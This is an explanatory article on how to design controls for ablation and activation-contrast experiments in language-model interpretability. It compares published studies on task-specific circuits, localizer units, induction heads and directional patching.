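| The control task starts at its floor | Specific, because the control cannot get worse |
| Both tasks fall to their floors after ablation | General, because any difference disappears |

If Huang had used accuracy, any fall on copying would have looked perfectly specific.

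The floor for accuracy can be above zero. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), Gemma 2 2B answered only 51% of two-choice Boolean logic questions correctly. Guessing would score 50%, so ablation could hardly make the model worse.

### Using other tasks' circuits as controls

In that study, Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were Boolean logic, addition, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

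For each of 1,000 prompts per task, one study scored the model's attention heads and MLP blocks and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that were kept for at least half of its prompts. The study repeated this with individual MLP neurons in place of those components. It calculated the scores with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient.

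They compared each circuit with a capacity-matched control, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of components of each type:

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / accuracy of intact model

If a model scores 90% intact, 80% with the control ablated and 30% with the circuit ablated, the necessity is (80 − 30)/90, or 0.56.

They also replaced the random control with the circuits for the other five tasks. If *D(A, B)* is the fall in accuracy on task *A* after ablating the circuit for task *B*, then

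specificity gap for *A* = *D(A, A)* − average of *D(A, B)* over the other tasks

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 50, 55, 58, 62 and 65 points. The average of those five is 58, so the gap is 2 points.

This comparison uses different circuits on the same task, unlike Huang's, which used the same heads on different tasks. Each term measures a drop in performance on that task, so the gap does not depend on whether some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. But disrupting a circuit with a large gap can still hurt performance on every other task.

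| Circuit units and method | Median share of a prompt's circuit that recurs | Necessity | Gap with zero ablation | Gap with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across prompts, but with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduces performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons are much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recur from one prompt to the next. The pattern is the same when ablated activations are set to their means instead of zero, so it is unlikely to result from zero being an unusual value for those activations.

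The small gap may partly be a floor effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contained about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing that much of the model would probably ruin performance on any task, so the gap could be close to zero even if a few of those blocks were specific to addition. A fully type-matched control is also impossible because only about two MLP blocks remain outside the circuit, so the circuit's necessity score is less informative than the formula suggests.

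Ablating the neurons that recur in circuits across IOI prompts left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. When they ablated the most important features for each prompt, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12–20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

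### Overlap needs a control too

The circuits also depended on the method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 for heads and MLP blocks, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

An overlap of 0.23 is low, but two random sets that each contain a tenth of a model's components would overlap by only about 0.05. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) included a random baseline when they compared circuits from two models trained to predict steps in short logical proofs. One model was dense, and the other was sparse, with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The overlap between the two models' groups of connections was sometimes close to the random baseline. The overlap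 between their selected heads was much higher but fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

### When the control contains the chosen components

A layer-matched control can become impossible in the same way as a type-matched one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used models' weights to estimate how strongly each head's output could affect later heads, then grouped closely connected heads into communities. In each model, one community contained most of the induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

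To test copying, Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The gain from repetition is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, the losses were 12.61 and 0.21 nats, a gain of 12.40. Replacing the outputs of the community's 30 heads with their means changed the losses to 12.41 and 11.76, which removed about 95% of the gain.

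Results for four of the six models show how much the controls can vary. The last three columns give the share of the gain that each ablation removed, and the control values are medians of five draws.

| Model | Heads in community | Community | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
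| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

On Pythia-2.8B, the community looks almost solely responsible for copying when compared with the size-matched control, but barely special when compared with the layer-matched one. The community contains more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so Wang could not match it by layer without reusing some of its heads. The layer-matched control included 222 of them, half of the community. Its large effect may only mean that removing half of the community is enough to stop most copying.

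The size-matched control uses only heads outside the community. There are 581 of these and each control uses 443, so any two draws share at least 305 heads, and five draws give little idea of how much the result could vary. The control also doesn't match the community's number of heads in each layer, so it cannot rule out an effect of layer. Still, the model kept about 97% of its gain after losing three-quarters of the heads outside the community. This is good evidence that the community contains most of the heads needed for copying, although it may also contain many unnecessary ones.

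Ablating fewer heads would allow a cleaner comparison. If a layer has 32 heads and the community includes 20 of them, a researcher could compare the effect of ablating the other 12 with that of ablating 12 from the community, then repeat the test with different sets of 12 from the community.

In GPT-Neo, ablating 32 random heads from outside the community destroyed most of the gain. Copying in this model seems easy to disrupt, which is a simpler explanation for its results. Wang treats the model as a caveat rather than as evidence for the community.

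The median of several controls can also hide an important result. In GPT-2 small, Wang separately ablated 24 community heads, leaving out the induction heads and one head that attends to the previous token. This removed 13.5% of the gain, compared with a median of 5.6% for five random controls. But one of the five removed 36.1%, so the effect of ablating the 24 heads was not clearly larger than that of a random control.

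Ablating the five induction heads in GPT-2 small together removed 60.8% of the gain, compared with 0.5% for matched random heads, and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats. None of these heads is among the five that Huang selected for copying in the same model. Huang's method may have missed them because it ablated one head at a time and induction heads can compensate for one another, though the two studies also used different prompts and replacement values.

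### Evidence of specific components

Some whole heads appear to be specific to a kind of task. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for heads that find an answer in a long text when the question and the relevant passage share no wording. They scored each head by how much it raised the right answer's logit using information from the passage, minus how much it did so using an equal length of other text.

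Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced retrieval performance from 0.401 to 0.000 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. When random heads were ablated instead, the score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402.

The method selects heads that raise the right answer's logit, so ablating them might lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues therefore tested another set of control heads, which also raised the right answer's logit strongly but drew mainly on text outside the relevant passage. Ablating these did about as little harm as ablating random heads.

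Their control tasks were matching cities to countries, recalling popular facts and doing simple sums. To compare these with retrieval, they defined

dissociation score = relative fall in retrieval − relative fall on control tasks

A score of 1 means the ablation destroyed retrieval without harming the control tasks. Gema and colleagues report that factual recall and arithmetic stayed at their original levels.

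These control tasks differ from retrieval in prompt length as well as in the task itself. The retrieval prompts had 1,000–5,000 tokens, while "What is 47 + 23?" has only a few. Heads that help the model process long texts in general, rather than retrieval specifically, could therefore give the same results. Putting the sums and factual questions after equally long texts would test this.

Sheng and Fu used control tasks much closer to their target task. Their models learned some proofs that require one logical rule and others that combine rules. The circuit for combined rules included components absent from the circuits for individual rules. In a sparse model, ablating these extra components reduced accuracy on combined rules but largely preserved accuracy on individual ones. The damage is therefore hard to explain as a general loss of the ability to read or write proofs.

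### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani found that 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six EAP-IG task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. Whether such components are part of the model's ability to add depends on how one defines a capability.

If a capability includes everything the model needs to perform a task, a component that every task needs is part of every capability. The appropriate comparison is then between the damage this component causes to the target task and the damage control components cause to it. Subtracting the damage to other tasks would cancel the component's contribution, much as an overmatched control prompt does. Li and Subramani similarly suggest that shared components might be reusable operations that help models generalise rather than a flaw in the circuits.

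The other answer is that a capability includes only the components specific to its task. Unplugging a computer stops it from doing arithmetic, but the power cable is not part of how it does arithmetic. On this view, researchers should measure specificity with a specificity gap or a dissociation score.

The two measurements can rank components in opposite orders:

| Component | Fall on addition | Average fall on control tasks | Difference |
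|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| B | 25 | 1 | 24 |

A researcher who wants to know which failures would stop the model from adding should start with A. Someone who wants to remove addition and leave other abilities intact should start with B.

Specificity also depends on the control tasks. If B recognises numbers, it will seem specific to addition when the control tasks are translation and naming capitals, but not when the control task is subtraction. A graded set of tasks, from subtraction to ordinary prose, would show how widely the model uses B.

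A component may also seem general because it is too large a unit to test. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and addition might depend on some of them and translation on others. Zeroing the whole block would harm both tasks even if no neuron served both. The greater specificity of neuron circuits is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

A component that performs one general operation can still carry different information in each task. One of the three shared heads in Llama-3.2-3B directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in IOI sentences. If patching in the head's activation from another addition problem changed the model's sum, and patching in its activation from another IOI sentence changed the name the model gave, then both answers would depend on information from the head, even though its operation was not specific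 to either task.

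## Whether contrastive activation and ablation agree

Researchers often contrast a model's activations on two sets of prompts to choose which components to ablate. The contrast and the ablation support different claims, even when the ablation harms the behaviour and the two results seem to confirm each other. The contrast shows that a component responds differently to the two sets. Adding a direction to the activations shows that changing them can induce the behaviour. Ablation shows that the behaviour depends on the component, given whatever value replaces it.

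### Why none of these claims implies the others

Suppose a model answers in French or English, whichever the prompt specifies. The table gives the activity of three invented components and the effect of changing each one.

| Component | Activity on French requests | Activity on English requests | Adding 5 on English requests | Zeroing on French requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 8 | 1 | No change | No change |
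| Switch | 0 | 0 | The model answers in French | No change |
| Sentence builder | 6 | 6 | No change | The model stops producing sentences |

The contrast finds only a component whose activation tracks the behaviour. No later component uses its output, so ablating it doesn't change the behaviour.

Adding activity to the component shows only that later layers would respond by producing French. The component is never active on these requests, so the model must choose its language in some other way.

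Ablation identifies only the sentence builder. Its activity is the same on both kinds of request, so it cancels out in the contrast. Adding to that activity has no effect because later components work the same whenever the sentence builder's output is above 4.

A component can also pass two of these tests and fail the third. For example, a component might respond to French requests and be able to induce French, but ablating it alone would change nothing if the model had a backup for it.

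The table lists the main methods. Patching along one direction, in the fourth row, replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen vector.

| Method | What the researcher compares | What cancels | Claim it supports | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast of activations | A component's average activity on two sets of prompts | Activity with the same average in both sets | The component responds differently to the two sets | Treating the response as a cause |
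| Adding a direction | Outputs with and without the added vector | Whatever the model does in both runs | This change can induce the behaviour | Assuming the model normally uses the direction |
| Patching a component | Outputs before and after copying in its activation from another prompt | Processing common to both prompts | The output depends on information that differs between the prompts | Extending the claim to shared processing |
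| Patching along one direction | The same, for one direction | The same, plus differences at right angles to the direction | Changing this part of the activation can change the output | Activating a pathway that the model does not normally use |
| Ablation | Outputs with the component intact and overwritten | Whatever the replacement preserves | The output depends on the component | Mistaking general damage for a specific role, or missing a component that has a backup |

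### From brain imaging to language models

Neuroscientists use a procedure called a localizer to find the brain regions that support a capability in a particular person. To find the language regions, they scan the person reading sentences and lists of made-up words, then keep the regions that respond more strongly to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to language models.

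1. Choose two sets of stimuli. They used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words.
2. Run the model on each stimulus and record the activation of every unit. A unit here is one number in the residual stream after one layer, so a Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units.
3. Calculate how reliably each unit distinguishes the two sets, using the formula below.
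4. Rank the units and keep the highest, such as the top 1%.
5. Set those units to zero and test the model. Do the same with random units for comparison.

The score in the third step is the *t*-value from Welch's *t*-test:

*t* = (mean⁺ − mean⁻) / √(*s₊²*/*n₊* + *s₋²*/*n₋*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the unit's activity in each set and *n* is the number of stimuli. The numerator is the unit's entry in a difference-of-means vector, so a localizer is a contrast direction with each entry divided by its uncertainty.

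This ranking depends on how consistent the difference in a unit's response is, as well as how large it is. With 240 stimuli per set, a unit that averages 50.2 on sentences and 50.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a *t*-value of about 22. A unit that averages 6 and 2, with a standard deviation of 3, has a *t*-value of about 15. The first unit ranks higher even though its averages differ by only 0.2. Zeroing it on a sentence removes 50.2 on average, about 250 times the difference for which it was selected.

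### Units that respond to language

For language, the contrast and the ablation agreed. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten models, all of which initially completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". When the researchers zeroed the top 1% of language-selective units, Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool", and other models also produced nonsense. Zeroing random units left the completion intact or nearly intact.

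Even zeroing 0.125% of units, or about 164 in the Llama example, clearly reduced scores on three language benchmarks (Cohen's *d* = 0.8). Zeroing the same number of random units had a small effect (*d* = 0.1). Scores fell much more on judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether it is positive or negative than on two inference tasks.

These results show that the selected units matter far more than random ones, but not that they are used only for language. Sentences differ from strings of non-words in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, so the contrast could select units involved in any of these. The benchmarks all tested language, and a model that produces nonsense would fail almost any written test. The units did respond more to sentences than to equations or computer code, but this evidence also comes from contrasting activations. The random units also weren't matched to the selected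 units for how much activity zeroing them would remove.

Contrastive activation and ablation can also agree for narrower abilities. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) localized the units most responsive to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, and reported that the models' grammatical performance depends on those units.

The first results outside language were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of the ten models, and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, in only four.

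### Units for beliefs and arithmetic

In August 2025, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested these two abilities on a larger scale in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters.

| Ability | Target stimuli | Control stimuli | Benchmarks |
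|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 10 false-belief stories | 10 false-photograph stories | ToMi, OpenToM, FanToM |
| Mathematical reasoning | 100 sums and subtractions with numbers from 100 to 200 | 100 with numbers from 1 to 20 | MATH, MathVista, MMStar |

In a false-belief story, a character has an outdated belief, for example because someone moved an object while the character was away. In a false-photograph story, a picture is out of date. Readers of both must keep track of an outdated version of events, but only the false-belief story requires them to attribute it to a person.

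Jamaa and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of units for each ability and measured the change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they zeroed the bottom 1% or a random 1%, drawing 15 random sets for each model.

Zeroing the top units did no significantly greater damage than zeroing the controls on any benchmark. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, zeroing the bottom units did significantly more damage than zeroing the top or random ones. The localizers also failed to separate arithmetic from theory of mind. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, zeroing the units selected for arithmetic lowered accuracy more than zeroing those selected for theory of mind.

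### Possible reasons for the failure

Ten stories per set may be too few. If none of a model's 131,072 units truly distinguished the two sets, about 1% of them would still have *t*-values above 2.55 by chance. A unit whose true difference was half a standard deviation would typically have a *t*-value of only 1.1, so chance could easily push it out of the top 1%. With 100 stimuli per set, its *t*-value would typically be 3.5, well above the chance threshold of about 2.35. The theory-of-mind localizer may therefore have selected many units at random. But the arithmetic localizer also failed, even though it had 100 stimuli per set.

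A more likely problem for arithmetic is overmatching, since the easy sums also require the model to add and subtract. Neuroscientists compare hard and easy sums to find brain regions that are more active during difficult tasks of many kinds. A transformer performs the same number of operations on each token however hard the sum is, so harder sums need not produce higher activity. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the stimuli.

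The bottom units may be poor controls. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active for the task, but define them in their appendix as the units with the lowest *t*-values. These values are negative, which means the units respond more to the control prompts. A unit that averages 2 on hard sums and 9 on easy ones would be in the bottom group although it clearly responds to arithmetic. This could explain why zeroing the bottom units reduced performance on MATH so much.

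Zero ablation may also have obscured the effect, because it removes a unit's constant activity as well as the variation that the localizer measured. In the residual stream, this can erase contributions unrelated to beliefs or arithmetic. If the resulting general damage is large in every group, a small specific effect is hard to detect.

The computation may also be distributed across thousands of units that can compensate for one another, in which case zeroing any 1% of them may have little effect. However, much smaller ablations disrupted language, so a model can depend heavily on a small group of units.

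Finally, the tests may not have been able to reveal much damage. The theory-of-mind questions had two options, so guessing would score 50%, and Jamaa and colleagues say that even these fairly simple questions were a substantial challenge in their set-up. They also compared averages across models, which could hide specialised units if, as the earlier study found, only a few models have them.

The results are good evidence against using these two localizers to identify the units behind an ability. They are weaker evidence against localizers in general, because the stimuli, controls and ablation all had problems.

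### A larger test of theory of mind

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues addressed several of these problems in *On Emergent Social World Models* (February 2026). They studied whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 stimuli, 100 per condition, based on material from brain-imaging studies.

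Some controls closely matched their target prompts. In one pair, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and he rejects it. The target question asks what Ben believes about Nora, while the control question asks how much money he will have. Both questions follow the same story, so the characters and setting can't explain a difference between the model's responses to them.

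They made eight localizers from this material and zeroed up to 1% of units in each of 20 models. As controls, they used the units with *t*-values closest to zero, which barely distinguished the two sets. The table gives the fall in performance, estimated by a regression across all models and localizers, with 95% credible intervals.

| Benchmarks | Fall compared with the intact model | Extra fall compared with zeroing control units |
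|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

By these figures, zeroing the control units did about three-quarters as much damage as zeroing the selected units. If the coefficients are in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, an extra fall of 0.06 would lower an accuracy of 70% by just over one percentage point. An effect this small would be easy to miss in a study with 11 models, so the results don't necessarily conflict with those of Jamaa and colleagues.

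The advantage over the control units also came mainly from three of the eight localizers, two based on false beliefs and one on the economic games. A shortage of stimuli can't easily explain why the other five failed. Tsvilodub and colleagues repeatedly set aside a tenth of the stimuli and checked whether the selected units still distinguished the two sets. A localizer based on moral judgements passed this check at least nine times out of ten, so its units responded reliably, but zeroing them did not do credibly more damage than zeroing the controls.

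It is also unclear whether the units are specific to reasoning about minds. Ablating them harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are, about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. This makes sense for false-belief stories, since a reader has to know where an object is to realise that a character is wrong about its location. Ablation did not credibly reduce performance on general language tests, but that estimate was too uncertain to show that ablation harmed pragmatics more than general language.

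### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Researchers similarly disagree about which attention heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined induction heads by how they copy repeated sequences, then argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning more generally. Later researchers proposed an alternative explanation, function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a representation of the task.

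Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their attention pattern on a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once.

Function-vector heads were identified by patching. The answers in a prompt's examples were shuffled so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and then one head's output was replaced with its mean output on prompts with correct examples. The head's score was the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.

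Function-vector heads and induction heads hardly overlapped. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But the scores were related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score.

Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy on new tasks more than ablating induction heads did. Ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. But when they excluded induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads, ablating the rest had about as little effect as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced accuracy after the equivalent exclusion.

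This comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers chose them by their effect on answers and chose induction heads by where they attend. They used different tasks to select and test the heads, so the result doesn't depend on particular tasks. But selecting heads by intervening on in-context learning should be better at finding the heads it depends on. Excluding shared heads also assigns all of them to the other explanation. If a head needs its copying ability to help represent the task, leaving it out underestimates the role of induction.

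The result also depended on the metric, and the two studies were partly measuring different abilities under the name "in-context learning". The 2022 study measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

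### Attention patterns that do not predict effects

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested whether heads with an attention pattern suited to a task matter for that task, using four tasks and three models with about a billion active parameters. On indirect object identification, Xu selected five heads that attended mainly to the correct name, like the name movers in GPT-2 small, and five that attended mainly to the repeated name, like the S-inhibition heads. The table gives the change in accuracy after ablation, in percentage points, with the average for random heads from the same layers in brackets.

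| Model | Heads attending to the correct name | Heads attending to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | +7 (+2.7) | −33 (−4.4) |
| OLMo 1B | −17 (−9.6) | −32 (−6.6) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −18 (−0.5) | +1 (−10.6) |

Of the three models, Pythia had the most selective head, which gave the correct name about 20 times as much attention as the other name. Yet Pythia's accuracy rose slightly when Xu ablated its five most selective heads. In OLMoE, the most selective head gave the correct name only about 8 times as much attention, but ablating the top five heads cut accuracy by 18 points.

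Some selective heads even lowered accuracy on the task. Given "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Alice lives in", a model should answer "Paris". When Xu ablated the five Pythia heads that best fitted the expected pattern on prompts like this, accuracy rose from 49% to 86.4%. The heads attended to both cities almost equally, and ablating each one separately also raised accuracy.

Whether an ablation appears to have an effect can also depend on the metric. Ablating the OLMoE heads that attended to the repeated name hardly changed accuracy, but it reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The heads affected how strongly the model favoured one name over the other, but usually not enough to change its answer.

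Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name on only 57% of prompts, whereas other researchers have found about 99%. This suggests a problem with at least that test. Xu also emphasises that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same most important type of head with the same size of effect. This shows little, because effect sizes rarely match exactly, and heads that attend to the previous token were the most important type in several combinations.

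Even so, attention patterns alone would have given the wrong answer in several cases. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) similarly found that a contrast can identify representations without showing which ones drive behaviour. Studdiford and Lupyan made small changes to prompts about everyday events and found some neurons that responded to specific content and others that responded to abstract structure. When they disturbed these neurons, they found that the ones that responded to content were mainly responsible for the match between the models' answers and people's.

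### The best detector may be a poor control

The same problem can arise with directions. For example, the first number in an activation might depend on both truth and topic, while the second depends only on topic.

| Statement | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | (5, 3) |
| False | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |

The difference of means, (2, 0), doesn't perfectly separate true statements from false ones, because a true statement on topic 1 and a false one on topic 2 both have a first number of 3. The direction (1, −1) separates them perfectly, since subtracting the second number from the first gives 2 for every true statement and 0 for every false one. But adding (1, −1) to an activation would also change the number that represents the topic, so it is less precise than adding (2, 0) for changing truth alone.

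In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark concluded, partly from causal evidence, that a simple difference of means identified truth directions better than other linear probes did. This is an early example of researchers judging a direction by its effect in the model as well as by how well it separates true statements from false ones.

### Patching a dormant pathway

An effect on the output may still not show that the model normally uses a direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is

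0 × first number + 2 × second number + 1 × third number

so it always equals *x*. The first number is disconnected, because it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in part of its activation from a run on 5.

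| What the researcher copies | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) sets the sum of the first two numbers to its value in the other run. The sum has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each number. This raises the second number from 0 to 2, which adds 4 to the output. The patch succeeds completely, although the network never uses the first two numbers to produce its output.

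A difference of means would avoid this mistake, because the second number never varies and its entry would therefore be 0. The risk is greater when a researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect, since the search can combine a number that varies but has no effect on the output with a dormant number that does affect it.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. They wanted the model to respond as if the two names had swapped positions.

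One of the tested directions was in an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the other was in the residual stream. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

| Location | Whole activation | DAS direction | Part of the direction that can affect the output |
|---|---|---|---|
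| MLP block | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect disappeared after the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, which can't affect the MLP's output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. An MLP block in GPT-2 small compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions can't affect its output.

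### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later parts of the model ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

To show this, they applied the test to the third number in the small network. Only the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of the direction (0, 0, 1) can affect the output. Patching along that part raised the output from 1 to just 1.8, so the test would reject the direction that everyone agrees is right.

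This calculation depends on leaving the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length. If a researcher rescales it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 after the same steps, so the test can't distinguish the two in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the three numbers can make either direction look like the real one.

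They answer that the same defence is much less plausible in GPT-2, where a rotation that made the MLP direction look genuine would have to mix activations from different components. Their argument also implies that almost any MLP block between two communicating components would contain such a direction, and they doubt that all of these blocks really carry the information.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the metric. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the model's answer. In the GPT-2 experiment, patching the residual stream changed the answer on 74.8% of prompts, but patching the MLP block changed it on only 4.2%, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything.

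The objection is a fair warning, but the logit difference in GPT-2 averaged about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often contribute to the same signal, and that three effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues found a direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. A direction chosen this way may only force one particular answer. Testing it on new facts would show whether it represents anything more general.

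### An order for the methods

The methods support one another best when each step tests a weakness of the one before.

1. Use a contrast to choose candidates, and check on new prompts that the difference persists.
2. Patch the candidates between matched prompts to test whether the information that differs affects the output. For a direction, also patch the whole component. If the direction has a much larger effect than the component that contains it, it may be using a dormant pathway.
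3. If the claim is that a direction can control the behaviour, add it to prompts that don't normally produce the behaviour, and compare it with other directions of the same length.
4. Ablate the candidates, separately and together, and compare the damage with that from control components. Use at least two replacement values.
5. Repeat the ablation on control tasks to find out whether the damage is specific.

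If the first step finds a component but the fourth shows no damage, the component may be an indicator or may have a backup. Ablating it together with other candidates can help distinguish these explanations.

A contrast can miss components that the model needs for both sets of prompts, so researchers should also ablate some low-ranked components. In the French example, this is the only way to find the component that builds sentences.
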